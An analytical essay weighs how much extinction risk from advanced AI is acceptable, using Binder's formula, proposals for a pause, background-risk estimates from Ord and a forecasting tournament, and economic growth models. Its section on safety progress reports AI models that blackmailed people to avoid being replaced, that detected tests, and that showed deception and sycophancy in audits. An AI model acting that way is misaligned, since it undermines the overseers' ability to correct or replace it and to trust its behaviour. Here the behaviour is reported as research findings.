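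Rivalry raises the limit further. In *The Suicide Region*, Tan uses a model to explain why the United States and China are investing faster in AI while acknowledging that it could cause a global catastrophe. Standard theory about investment under uncertainty predicts that they would delay, but in Tan's model each side tries to move before the other.

Binder's formula can take account of this too. Let *h* be the yearly rate at which a rival might deploy first, and *c* the probability that the rival's system would cause a catastrophe. With later risk near zero, the permitted risk becomes

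*p\** = (*b* + *hc*)/(*b* + *s* + *h*).

If *h* is 5% a year and *c* is 30%, the permitted risk is about 10%, compared with 0.9% when there is no rival. But if the rival's system would always be as safe as one's own, the threat of the rival deploying first makes no difference to humanity's chance of survival, and the permitted risk goes back to 0.9%. An actor can therefore justify a higher risk only by believing that its rival is more careless. Both sides in a race can believe that, and then both will take risks that neither would take alone. An agreement that removed the threat would remove this reason for both sides to hurry.

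### Whether a pause would hold

Binder models humanity as a single decision-maker that can wait as long as it likes while its safety researchers keep working. Bostrom lists ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could go wrong. Most of these problems change a quantity in the calculation.

| Effect | Ways it could happen, from Bostrom's list |
|---|---|
| Others keep building | Developers go underground or move to less cooperative countries. Some parties to an international agreement cheat. An exemption for national security moves the work to the military, with less oversight and more emphasis on destruction. |
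| Safety work slows, or the eventual system is riskier | Box-ticking crowds out real safety work. Chips and algorithms keep improving, so AI leaps ahead when the pause ends. |
| Background danger rises | Countries accuse each other of cheating and come into conflict. The campaign draws attention to AI's strategic importance and intensifies competition. A recession makes people see the world as a fight over limited resources. Some campaigners turn to violence. Dangers from existing AI last longer without better AI to counter them. Enforcement pushes the world towards totalitarianism. |
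| The timing goes wrong | A pause comes too early and leaves people unwilling to pause again. Governments ignore the calls, no catastrophe follows and the people who gave the warning lose credibility. AI companies close ranks against safety researchers. A temporary pause becomes permanent. |

Bostrom gives no probabilities for these failures, so we cannot conclude from his list that waiting is worse than deploying. Some of them depend on who pauses. A company that is ahead of its competitors could use its lead for extra safety work without any new regulator, and its pause would end by itself when a competitor caught up. But Bostrom thinks leads currently last only a few months. A national moratorium could last longer, though it would be more likely to push work into the military or abroad. A strictly enforced international ban could prevent both, but it might become permanent, because development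 could not continue in any country. Bostrom sees more hope in a limited agreement by the United States and China to suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their biggest data centres are idle.

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, recommends a more ambitious version called Plan A. The American and Chinese governments would delay superintelligence from 2030, when the project otherwise expects it, to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the plan calls for a "verified slowdown", with companies in several countries scaling up slowly. According to Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the project estimates that the two countries could locate 98.5% of existing AI chips and move them to data centres that each side could audit. The technology to monitor these centres would take another year or two to develop.

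The remaining 1.5% of chips is one reason not to wait much longer. The project calculates that a country secretly using them would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Alexander thinks the deal is more likely to collapse. The START treaties between the United States and Russia lasted a few decades, but the nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. Chips and algorithms would also keep improving until someone could train a dangerous system on the kind of hardware a university owns. Alexander adds Binder's point that the risk from AI falls during a delay while other risks build up. He thinks this would justify waiting somewhat longer than the other problems allow, but for decades, not centuries.

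A pause can be worthwhile even if it is shorter than the best length. In the example where the transition risk starts at 20% and safety work cuts it by a tenth each year, the best delay is 29 years. If an agreement held for only ten, humanity would deploy at a risk of 7%, far above the permitted 0.9%. Its chance of reaching safety would still be 92%, compared with 80% for deploying at once and 96% for waiting the full 29 years. Three quarters of the benefit comes in the first ten years, because cutting the risk by a tenth removes more when the risk is higher. This assumes that safety work continues at full speed and that nobody deploys during the pause.

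Yudkowsky and Soares want a much longer halt. They think catastrophe is almost certain if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods, and Binder's model favors a long delay for people who believe this. If the transition risk is 99% and safety work cuts it by 1% a year, the best delay is about 240 years. That delay would give humanity a 72% chance of reaching safety, compared with 1% if it deployed superintelligence immediately. Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that waiting would sacrifice less than proponents of AI suppose, because medical research and narrower AI systems could provide many of the hoped-for cures. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, another page on their book's website, accepts that some governments might try to build superintelligence anyway. It calls for monitoring and strict enforcement, and cites treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons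 as precedents.

*Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* describes how the two camps disagree. The camp behind the plan is sympathetic to a full shutdown but does not recommend one, because it thinks a shutdown would be unstable and hard to win support for. Soares calls the plan's scenario the best concrete vision of a positive future he has seen, but doubts it would work as written. Under the plan, AI systems about as capable as the best human experts would do much of the alignment research, and Soares expects people working with such systems to settle on wrong answers. But he thinks the attempt might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to shut down AI development.

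The disagreement is partly about whether safety work needs advanced AI. Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest once researchers have a system that is ready to deploy, since they can test the real thing and use its abilities in their work. He imagines very rapid progress for weeks or months, then about a year of fast progress, then a long slowdown as researchers run out of tractable problems. If he is right, a halt that begins too early would not include the most productive period. But much of the apparent progress in that period would be illusory if Soares is right.

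### How fast safety work lowers the risk

Researchers can measure some kinds of safety progress. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, reported in *Alignment is not solved* that models had improved a lot over six months of 2025. His team used automated auditing, in which one AI system tries to make another misbehave by putting it in tempting situations, such as an imminent shutdown, and a third system judges the result. By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September, was much better aligned than the models Anthropic had released in May, and Claude Opus 4.5, released in November, was better still. The rate at which models blackmailed people to avoid being replaced fell to roughly zero after fairly simple changes to training.

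Leike calls the measure very imperfect but the best available. Some models can detect tests, though he thinks this accounts for only a small part of the improvement at Anthropic. The larger difficulty is that the improvement came while his team could still read and understand what the models were doing. Leike described this as alignment "on easy mode" and said that aligning systems whose actions people can no longer follow was an unsolved problem.

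More recently, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner automated part of the research by having AI systems propose training methods and data to reduce ten kinds of failure, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods reduced the failures significantly while largely preserving the models' general abilities. The authors chose these failures because public benchmarks already measured them, and they say that it is hard to measure whether automating alignment research brings aligned AI any closer.

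None of this gives a value for *s*, the rate at which the chance of an existential catastrophe falls. A model could fail half as many tests and be just as likely to cause a catastrophe if the tests leave out whatever would cause it. The stakes also rise with capability. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) concludes that models are becoming better aligned as they become more capable, but not quickly enough to keep up with the higher stakes. If so, transition risk could be rising while every benchmark improves, and *s* would be negative. If a pause held capabilities still, the same safety work might reduce the risk.

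Expert estimates measure the relevant risk, but a change in them can reflect either progress in reducing it or a revised view of how hard the problem was to begin with. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8% in January 2026. The new figure assumes no further progress on alignment. He lowered it partly because current models had turned out better aligned than he expected. Extrapolating this as a yearly cut of more than 80% would be a mistake, because much of the fall may come from learning that the problem was easier than he had thought.

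Bostrom separates the two effects in one of his models. Safety work steadily lowers the risk, while occasional tests give the decision-maker imperfect information about how high it is. The best plan is then to deploy early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing, rather than to set a fixed date. Bostrom warns that the tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing to let the results change their decision.

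Other estimates tie risk to the time and effort that go into safety. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025), chief scientist at the AI safety group Redwood Research, put the risk of an AI takeover at 7% if strong international cooperation allows ten years of heavy investment in safety, and at 75% if hardly anyone makes a dedicated effort. If the whole difference came from the ten years, safety work would be cutting the risk by about 21% a year. Time alone would probably achieve less, because the better scenario also has far more money, cooperation and political will. Greenblatt has also written, as quoted by Transformer, that risk seems "very elastic to how much people try".

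If Greenblatt is right about that, *s* is partly a matter of choice. A company that cuts its safety budget lowers *s*, which raises the risk the formula permits it to take. A regulator who sets a limit with the formula should therefore use the rate that a serious safety effort could achieve, whatever the company is doing.

The formula can be similarly misleading when safety progress stalls temporarily. Suppose the transition risk is 5% and safety work will make no progress for five years, until a new method halves the risk. During the stall *s* is zero, so the formula permits almost any risk. But waiting five years adds only about 0.5% in background risk and lowers the transition risk by 2.5 percentage points. Binder acknowledges that the rule only compares deploying now with waiting slightly longer. When progress is uneven, the decision-maker has to compare the total risk for each possible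 length of delay.

When *s* is uncertain, the permitted risk depends on the average of the possible rates of progress. If the yearly cut is equally likely to be 10% or 0.1%, the limit is about 2%. Averaging the permitted risks for the two rates, 0.9% and 50%, would wrongly give about 25%. The correct limit would be even lower than 2% if a few years of waiting could reveal which rate was correct.

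The decision also does not always require a precise estimate of *s*, the yearly rate at which safety work reduces the transition risk. If later risk is near zero, waiting is worthwhile whenever *s* is greater than *b*(1 − *p*)/*p*. With a background risk (*b*) of 0.1% a year and a transition risk (*p*) of 20%, safety work has to cut the transition risk by only 0.4% a year, so even very slow progress is enough. At the 2% transition risk that Aaronson was willing to accept, it has to cut the risk by nearly 5% a year, and researchers cannot tell with present methods of measurement whether it does.

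## Estimating the danger humanity faces without advanced AI

The examples so far have mostly used a background risk of 0.1% a year, which is only a round number. A real estimate of *b* has to cover everything that could cause an existential catastrophe before anyone deploys advanced AI, including engineered pandemics, nuclear war, climate change and technologies not yet invented. It must leave out the danger from advanced AI itself, which *p* already covers, and the danger that a rival deploys first, which has its own term in the formula.

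Whatever existing AI systems add to the other dangers is part of *b*, because those systems would still exist if nobody built anything more advanced. People can already misuse them to break into computer networks or get help making a pathogen.

### Ord's estimates

The usual starting point is *The Precipice*, where Ord estimated the chance that each danger would cause an existential catastrophe within a hundred years. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* reproduces most of his figures.

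| Danger | Chance within a century |
|---|---|
| AI | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen human-made dangers | 1 in 30 |
| Other human-made dangers | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Asteroids, volcanoes and other natural dangers | 1 in 10,000 |
| **All dangers together** | **1 in 6** |

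Ord's estimates are his own degrees of belief after reviewing the evidence, not the output of a model. For AI, he began with the common expert view that machines able to outperform people at almost every task had about an even chance of arriving within a century. He then judged how likely such machines were to take control of humanity's future. In putting the risk from AI at one in ten, he assumed that people will make a serious effort to make AI safe. He asks readers to treat each figure as the right order of magnitude, and says it could easily be three times too high or too low.

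If the risks are independent, the chance of escaping all of them is the chance of escaping AI multiplied by the chance of escaping everything else. Ord's estimates imply a 5/6 chance of escaping all the risks and a 9/10 chance of escaping AI. Dividing the first by the second gives a 92.6% chance of escaping everything else, so the non-AI risk is about 7% a century, or roughly 0.08% a year. Combining Ord's separate estimates for the non-AI risks gives nearly 9% a century. The two results differ because Ord rounded his figures and did not expect them to add up exactly.

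Engineered pandemics and dangers that nobody has yet foreseen account for equal shares of the estimated non-AI risk, each more than a third, while nuclear war and climate change contribute very little. The largest parts of the estimate are therefore based on the least evidence.

### Counting the AI risk twice

Using Ord's full one in six, which includes the risk from AI, would give a background risk of 0.18% a year, more than twice the correct figure. If safety work cuts the transition risk by 10% a year, this error raises the permitted risk from 0.7% to 1.7%, because it counts the danger of AI as a reason to build AI.

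Including AI risk in *b* causes a larger error when the estimated risk from AI is higher. Suppose a regulator raises its estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe this century from 10% to 50% and leaves every other estimate alone. The total risk is now 54%. Calculating *b* from that total would raise the permitted risk to about 7%, so the regulator would let companies take four times as much risk as before because AI looked more dangerous. If *b* excludes AI risk, the limit stays at 0.7%.

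The best-known estimates are easy to misuse here because they are totals that include the risk from AI. *High risk, low reward* cites Ord's one in six and a 2008 conference in Oxford, whose participants gave a median 19% chance of human extinction by 2100. It also cites the astronomer Martin Rees, who gave civilization a 50% chance of collapsing by the same date. Rees's figure is also unsuitable because humanity might recover from a collapse.

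### What forecasters expect

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, partly to see whether people who disagreed about these dangers could change each other's minds. From June to October, 89 "superforecasters" and 80 experts made forecasts, first alone and then in teams that wrote out their arguments. Superforecasters have an unusually good record of predicting political and economic events over short periods. The experts were not representative of their fields. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

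Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 in time to award a prize, so the organisers rewarded participants for predicting what the other participants would forecast, as Hadshar explains in an account written with the institute. Superforecasters did better at this, mainly because they were good at predicting other superforecasters, and they may simply have known their own circle well.

The tournament defined extinction as a fall in the human population to below 5,000. These are the median forecasts for 2100:

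| Cause of extinction | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.01% | 1% |
| Natural pathogens | 0.0018% | 0.01% |
| AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Any cause | 1% | 6% |

The totals in the last row also appear in *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Subtracting the AI forecasts leaves about 0.6% for the superforecasters and 3% for the experts. The expert figure is rough, since the total is a median across several fields and the AI figure comes from AI specialists alone. The superforecasters' forecasts for the named dangers other than AI, including asteroids and other natural causes, add up to only 0.09%. The organisers asked about the total separately, so the remaining half a percentage point could be a deliberate allowance for unknown dangers or an inconsistency.

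The next table gives each estimate as a yearly rate. Its last column gives the permitted risk if safety work cuts the transition risk by 10% a year and the risk after the transition is near zero.

| Estimate | Non-AI risk | Yearly rate | Permitted risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | 7% in a century | 0.08% | 0.7% |
| Experts | 3% by 2100 | 0.04% | 0.4% |
| Superforecasters, total without AI | 0.6% by 2100 | 0.008% | 0.08% |
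| Superforecasters, named dangers only | 0.09% by 2100 | 0.001% | 0.01% |

The highest rate is almost seventy times the lowest. Some of this gap comes from differing definitions, because Ord also counts permanent collapses that leave survivors. But he and the superforecasters also disagree about which dangers are greatest. Ord thinks engineered pandemics are about 33 times as dangerous as nuclear war, whereas the superforecasters think nuclear war is seven times as dangerous as engineered pathogens.

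*b* and *p* have to use the same definition of catastrophe. Superforecasters gave nuclear weapons a 4% chance of killing a tenth of humanity within five years, more than fifty times their estimate for nuclear extinction. Using the 4% for *b* and the chance that AI kills everyone for *p* would badly overstate the case for building AI.

The experts' 1% estimate for engineered pathogens is weak evidence. Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that the organisers worried that discussing the question might give people dangerous ideas, so they asked it only in surveys before and after the tournament. Only seven biology experts answered the second survey. The experts also expected no biological attack to kill even 100,000 people by 2050, which is hard to reconcile with a 1% chance of extinction. Williams suggests that they may have been thinking of causes the other questions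 left out, such as an AI releasing a pathogen. If so, *b* still includes part of the risk from AI.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that four months of argument, with rewards for good reasoning, had barely moved either side. The forecasters' track record hasn't settled the disagreement so far. By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compared them with the forecasts. Superforecasters and experts had been about equally accurate, and a participant's accuracy had almost no correlation with how high they thought the long-term risks were.

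Both groups underestimated how quickly AI would improve. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and experts an 8.6% chance, that an AI system would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI reached that level in July 2025. So any 2022 estimate of a danger that AI can make worse is probably out of date.

### Dangers that last and dangers that pass

Dividing a century's risk by a hundred gives an average annual rate for that century. This may be good enough for assessing a delay of ten or twenty years. But comparing building advanced AI with never building it requires extending that rate indefinitely, and the non-AI estimates above only run to about 2120.

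Some dangers other than AI may also be transition risks, which come with a new technology and then pass. A reader of Thorstad's *Three mistakes* gave an example of how much this matters. A ship's crew must put up a sail once, with a 50% chance that someone falls overboard, and the voyage is otherwise safe. Nobody knows when they will do it. The last century passed without an attempt, so Laplace's rule of succession, a standard rule for such cases, puts the chance of one in the next century at a third. The chance that someone falls overboard in that century is therefore about 17%.

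If humanity survives each preceding century, the risk drops to 10% in the second century, under 7% in the third and 1.3% in the tenth. By then humanity will probably have built advanced AI, and if it hasn't, it is evidently in no hurry to do so. Applying the first century's 17% risk to every later century would give humanity a 16% chance of surviving ten centuries and practically no chance of surviving a hundred. The correct figures are 58% and 51%.

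Nuclear weapons are an exception. Their invention was a single event, but the danger has lasted ever since, rising and falling with relations between the countries that own them. Future technologies could follow the same pattern.

The difference is large when calculated from Ord's table. The dangers that clearly persist (nuclear war, environmental damage and natural causes) add up to a risk of about 0.003% a year. If the other dangers all fall within this century and then pass, humanity can expect to survive about another 29,000 years without AI. If they continue at the same rate forever, it can expect about 1,100. If successful AI would give humanity 100,000 years, as in the original example, the permitted risk from AI when the alternative is never to build it is 71% in the first case and 99% in the second.

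Engineered pandemics are the hardest danger to classify. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* counts them among the dangers that come with a new technology. But people will not forget how to make a pathogen once they have learned, so the danger could last until defences can stop any outbreak. Counting engineered pandemics as a persistent danger instead shortens the expected future without AI from 29,000 years to about 2,600.

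If the true background risk is uncertain, the expected rate also falls the longer humanity survives. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 0.15% or 0.01% a year, an average of 0.08%. If humanity is still here in a thousand years, the true rate was probably the lower one, and the average falls to about 0.04% even though the world has not become safer.

### Whether existing AI systems already raise the danger

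Biology is the best-studied case. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a survey of 46 experts and 22 leading forecasters. The median expert estimated a 0.3% chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, by accident or on purpose. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Most participants did not expect AI to do this until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done it by April 2025.

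The results of a trial in a real laboratory were less alarming. Active Site, a non-profit organisation, gave 153 novices eight weeks to try tasks involved in producing a virus. All could use the internet, and about half could also use AI models from mid-2025. Only 5.2% of those with AI completed the three main tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that forecasters had expected 27% of the AI group to succeed. After seeing the result, the forecasters lowered their median estimate of the probability of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%.

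That reassurance may not last, because a new trial could well find that AI helps. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reexamined the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. In one task, the original analysis suggested that 56 people in the AI group had chosen the right materials and only 12 of them had succeeded, which made manual skill look like the main obstacle. In fact, only 29 had used materials and a method that could have worked. The models had often given bad advice, and models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes.

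There are other signs that *b* is rising. Scientists have used AI to produce novel viruses, and *Newly created viruses are a warning* (Guerra, 2026) treats this as a reason to build defences before anyone has a working AI-assisted weapon. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes individuals running hacking campaigns that would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. Those campaigns stole data and money and did not come close to threatening humanity's survival, but they show AI replacing scarce expertise, which is also the main fear in biology. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reports that the company also stopped some biological research but could not tell whether it was legitimate.

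None of this measures extinction risk. An epidemic that kills 100,000 people is far smaller than one that kills everybody, and help that lets novices cause more small outbreaks might do little to make the worst one possible. The experts' estimates of 0.3% and 1.5% suggest that AI would multiply the risk of smaller epidemics by five. If it also multiplied the extinction risk from engineered pandemics by five, then on Ord's figures *b* would rise from 0.08% to about 0.2% a year, and the permitted risk from 0.7% to about 2%. On the superforecasters' figures, the increase would hardly matter, because they thought the danger was tiny to begin with.

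A higher *b* makes waiting more dangerous, so it strengthens the case for building advanced AI soon, unless something else would reduce the danger. The experts in the biosecurity survey thought two measures that don't require advanced AI would reduce the risk of a large epidemic. If AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesize influenza, they put the yearly chance of such an epidemic at 1.25%. Their estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies also made their safeguards hard to bypass and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen orders and customers.

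*b* also depends on what people do while they wait. If companies stop making their models more capable, the danger from misuse should grow more slowly, though anyone who has already downloaded a model can keep it. If they keep releasing stronger models and hold back only the most advanced, *b* could rise throughout the delay.

Under the formula, a company with weak safeguards could be allowed to take more risk, because misuse of its products would raise *b*. A regulator should therefore calculate the limit using the background risk that would remain under good safeguards.

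## Checking whether the dangerous period would end without advanced AI

A 99% risk from advanced AI can look worth taking only if the world would stay dangerous forever without it. If the danger would pass anyway, the most AI could do is end it sooner.

Suppose the non-AI risk in Ord's estimates, 7.4% a century, lasts two more centuries and then drops as low as successful AI would have taken it. Without AI, humanity has a 92.6% chance of surviving each century and about an 86% chance of surviving both. Deploying AI now does better only if the transition risk is below about 14%. With a risk of *r* per century for *N* centuries, the permitted risk is

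*p\** = 1 − (1 − *r*)^*N*,

which is simply the total danger still to come.

| Centuries until the danger ends | Permitted risk |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7% |
| 2 | 14% |
| 5 | 32% |
| 10 | 54% |
| 20 | 79% |
| 50 | 98% |

These limits assume that humanity must deploy AI now or never. If it can wait for safer AI, the permitted risk is the lower of the figure in the table and the limit from waiting. When safety work cuts the transition risk by 10% a year, the limit from waiting is 0.7%, so the danger ending in two centuries makes no difference. When safety work cuts it by 0.1% a year, the limit from waiting is 43%, so the 14% limit applies instead. A natural end to the danger therefore matters most to people who expect safety research to reduce the risk slowly.

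The permitted risk also depends on how safe the world would become without advanced AI. If the danger ended after two centuries but left ten times as much yearly risk as successful AI would, humanity's expected future would be ten times as long with successful AI as it would be after the danger ended without it. The permitted risk would then rise from 14% to about 91%. Most of that increase comes from the very distant future. Someone who cared only whether humanity was still alive in a thousand years would permit about 20%, assuming a later yearly risk of 0.01% without advanced AI and 0.001% with successful AI.

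### The length of the danger and the risk that follows it

In a study for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, Muñoz Morán considers an example in which humanity faces a 20% risk spread over the next century, then a risk of 0.01% a year until year 10,000. Halving the risk for the next five years would add 28.6 expected years to humanity's future. The table extends this example to longer dangerous periods and adds the transition risk worth taking if successful AI would immediately lower the risk to 0.01% a year.

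| Length of the danger | Gain from halving the risk for five years | Permitted risk from AI, if the alternative is never to build |
|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 29 years | 19% |
| 500 years | 13 years | 63% |
| 1,000 years | 6 years | 84% |

A higher risk after the first century lowers both figures. If it were 0.1% a year with or without AI, the gain in the top row would shrink to five years and the permitted risk to 11%.

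In the study, a small, five-year cut in risk was worth about 18 times as much when a time of perils gave way to safety as when the risk stayed constant. When the risk declined gradually, the cut was worth only about 5% more than under constant risk. Adding a second dangerous period after a safe interval lowered the value by about a fifth (a quarter, according to the study's summary). Rethink Priorities' *How bad would human extinction be?* concludes that reducing risk has vast value only in certain scenarios, each of which requires many assumptions. Anyone who expects the danger to end without AI therefore has to explain what would end it, how soon and how completely.

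### Growing rich enough to buy safety

Economists have offered the most detailed answer. As countries get richer, some kinds of pollution rise and then fall, a pattern called the environmental Kuznets curve. Leopold Aschenbrenner, in the first version of *Existential Risk and Growth* (2020), argued that existential risk could follow the same path. In the model, part of the workforce produces goods for consumption and the rest produces safety. The risk at any time is

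δ = δ̄ × *C*^ε × *H*^(−β),

where *C* is consumption, *H* is the output of the safety sector and δ̄ is a constant. The exponents ε and β set how strongly consumption raises the risk and safety output lowers it. If both are 1, doubling consumption doubles the risk and doubling safety output halves it, so risk falls whenever safety output grows faster than consumption.

As people get richer, extra consumption adds less to their lives and they have more to lose if everyone dies, so they have more reason to shift workers into safety jobs. While they are still poor, they put up with rising danger, but later they spend so much on safety that the risk falls towards zero.

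*High risk, low reward* summarises two conditions on which survival depends. The value of extra consumption must drop quickly as people get richer, and consumption must not raise risk much faster than safety output lowers it. If the second condition fails badly, catastrophe may be unavoidable no matter how much people spend.

Catastrophe can be certain eventually even if the yearly risk keeps falling forever. This happens if the risk halves each time the elapsed time doubles, because the sum of the yearly risks then grows without limit. But if the yearly risk starts at 0.1% and falls by 1% of its value each year, humanity has about a 90% chance of never suffering a catastrophe.

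Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, rebuilt the model so that technology itself creates the danger. The level of technology, *A*, sets how much people could consume. A planner lets them consume a fraction *x* of that and gives up the rest for safety, through bans on risky methods or spending on things like detecting pandemics. The risk becomes

δ = δ̄ × *A*^α × *x*^β.

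Here too, survival requires two things. First, β must exceed α, which means that people could always reduce the risk by holding consumption steady and putting all further gains in capacity into safety. Second, each doubling of consumption must more than halve the value of one more unit. If it only halves that value, the planner's safety spending grows too slowly and catastrophe is certain.

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, the risk is 0.1% a year today and rises for about 25 years before falling. Humanity's chance of surviving for ever is about 65%. They chose some of the inputs to make the curve easy to see, so this is not a forecast, but it illustrates how the growth argument could affect the permitted risk. If giving up AI left humanity on this path, and successful AI would bring complete safety, the permitted risk would be 35%.

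The simulated time of perils is also long. With these inputs, the risk eventually halves about every 170 years and takes more than a thousand years to fall to the 0.001% a year used in earlier examples. The quick transition that many people imagine would require faster growth or much more effective safety spending.

### Whether faster progress is safer

Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that faster technological progress can lower the total risk even while it raises the risk in the short run. Suppose humanity has to pass through a series of dangerous technological stages before it reaches safe ones. Moving twice as fast halves the time spent at each stage. If the stages would have taken two centuries at a risk of 7.4% a century, the total risk falls from 14% to 7%. Stopping progress is the worst choice in this model because humanity would then face the current danger forever.

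Wealth adds to the effect because richer people spend more on safety and because expecting a better future gives people reason to protect it sooner. In the simulation, advancing technology by ten years raises the yearly risk from about 0.10% to 0.12% but increases the chance of long-term survival by about 0.7 percentage points.

This gives only modest support for taking a risk with AI. In the simulation, if advanced AI's only benefit were to bring technology forward by ten years, the highest acceptable one-time risk would be about 1.1%. That limit would be higher only if AI sped up progress by much more or reduced the danger in some other way.

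The result is also weaker for dangers that come from developing a technology rather than from having it. If each new invention carries a fixed risk, faster invention brings the risks forward without changing their total. Faster development could raise the total if running many risky projects at once is more dangerous than running them one after another, although well-chosen safety policy can offset this. When all the risk comes from development, stopping development completely is safest. The transition risk from AI comes from developing it, so the general case for faster progress doesn't justify rushing to develop advanced AI.

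In the December 2025 version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that the speed of technological progress that minimises total risk is typically above zero and may easily be high. They object to models that treat halting progress as perfectly safe, since some risky technologies already exist.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) applies the distinction to AI development itself. In its main scenario, humanity has a one in four chance of survival. Half of the accumulated hazard comes from time spent with dangerous systems and half from the steps to more capable ones, so humanity has an even chance of surviving each. Going half as fast would double the hazard from time spent with dangerous systems, and the overall chance of survival would drop to one in eight if safety researchers learned nothing in the extra time. In the paper, safety research lowers all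 later risk, so slower development can still be safer if researchers learn fast enough.

These models pose a problem for anyone who wants to forgo AI and rely on growth for security, because forgoing AI might slow growth. If technology permanently advanced half as fast, humanity would spend twice as long at each stage. The simulated chance of survival would fall from 65% to 42% at best, and the permitted risk from AI would rise from 35% to at least 58%. Progress that stopped being exponential could be worse still. With the simulation's inputs, catastrophe would be certain even if technology grew with the fourth power of time.

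### Thorstad's objections to the growth argument

Thorstad considers Aschenbrenner's argument among the best for the time-of-perils hypothesis, but he doubts, among other things, that consumption causes most of the danger. People who think existential risk is high mainly fear AI and engineered diseases, which become more dangerous as technology advances. Replacing consumption with technology in the 2020 formula would not be enough to fix this, because both sectors of that model use technology and the proofs might no longer hold.

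The 2024 version addresses this objection with a model in which better technology raises the risk directly, and the risk still rises and then falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say in a footnote that they believe the new model is robust to Thorstad's criticism.

Thorstad also points out that safety technology can be dangerous. No amount of extra labour would let people stop a large asteroid with today's equipment. They would first have to learn how to deflect one, and Ord and others think that research would be a bad idea because miners and armies could use the same technology to move asteroids, and would be more likely to send one towards Earth than away from it.

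The new model requires β to exceed α, which amounts to assuming that people can always make themselves safer by giving up the gains from new technology. That assumption can fail if some dangers have no defence, or only defences that create new dangers. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that catastrophe would then be unavoidable unless consumption fell to zero. The growth argument therefore depends on whether defence against threats such as engineered pandemics will stay affordable as those threats grow, which the model cannot be used to determine.

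Thorstad's last objection is that people do not spend the right amount on safety. Every country benefits when another reduces a global risk, so each would rather leave the expense to others. Politicians also think about the next election, and much of the loss from extinction would fall on people not yet born. In the forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, Carl Shulman adds that wealth doesn't remove the fear of being conquered, which may lead even rich governments to keep building dangerous weapons.

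Trammell and Aschenbrenner concede much of this. The planner in their model can care fairly little about the distant future, but must act for everyone and weigh safety sensibly against consumption. In one of their examples, safety measures improve on a fixed schedule, and speeding up technology reduces the chance of long-term survival to zero. They also recognise that speeding up vaccines and discouraging the engineering of pathogens could be better than speeding up everything. Still, only a severe and lasting policy failure would make faster general progress more dangerous overall.

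### Growing wiser

Sagan and Ord hoped that humanity would become wise enough to handle its power. Ord compares humanity to a young person who may yet acquire virtues such as patience, prudence and unity. Thorstad replies that neither writer explains why this would happen soon or how it would reduce risk by several orders of magnitude.

Thorstad tests the idea by considering governments that become more united or more patient. If a government that serves 5% of the world's people became a world government, it would serve twenty times as many people, so by this reasoning reducing existential risk would become about twenty times as important to it. The hypothesis needs a far larger improvement. For India and China, which each have more than 15% of the world's people, the increase would be less than sevenfold. Governments could become more patient by appointing commissioners or citizens' assemblies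 to represent future generations, but voters would probably reject a government much more patient than they are.

A united world would have less reason to fight wars or race to build weapons, an important benefit that the calculation about unity leaves out. Unity could therefore remove some dangers as well as lead people to care more about the rest. But unity would have to arrive soon for this to strengthen the case that the dangerous period would end without advanced AI, and Thorstad is right that nobody has given a good reason to expect unity within a century or two.

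### Settling space

Sagan proposed settling space as the way out, and the astronomer Milan Ćirković has argued that humanity has no other viable way to survive in the long term. Thorstad agrees that settling space would protect people from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts all natural risks together at only one in 10,000 this century. Thorstad doubts that a few colonists on Mars could hold out against a superintelligent machine that had taken over Earth, and he thinks people able to design a pandemic that killed everyone on Earth could probably get it to Mars. The distances between stars might give real protection, but humanity will not settle many star systems for millennia.

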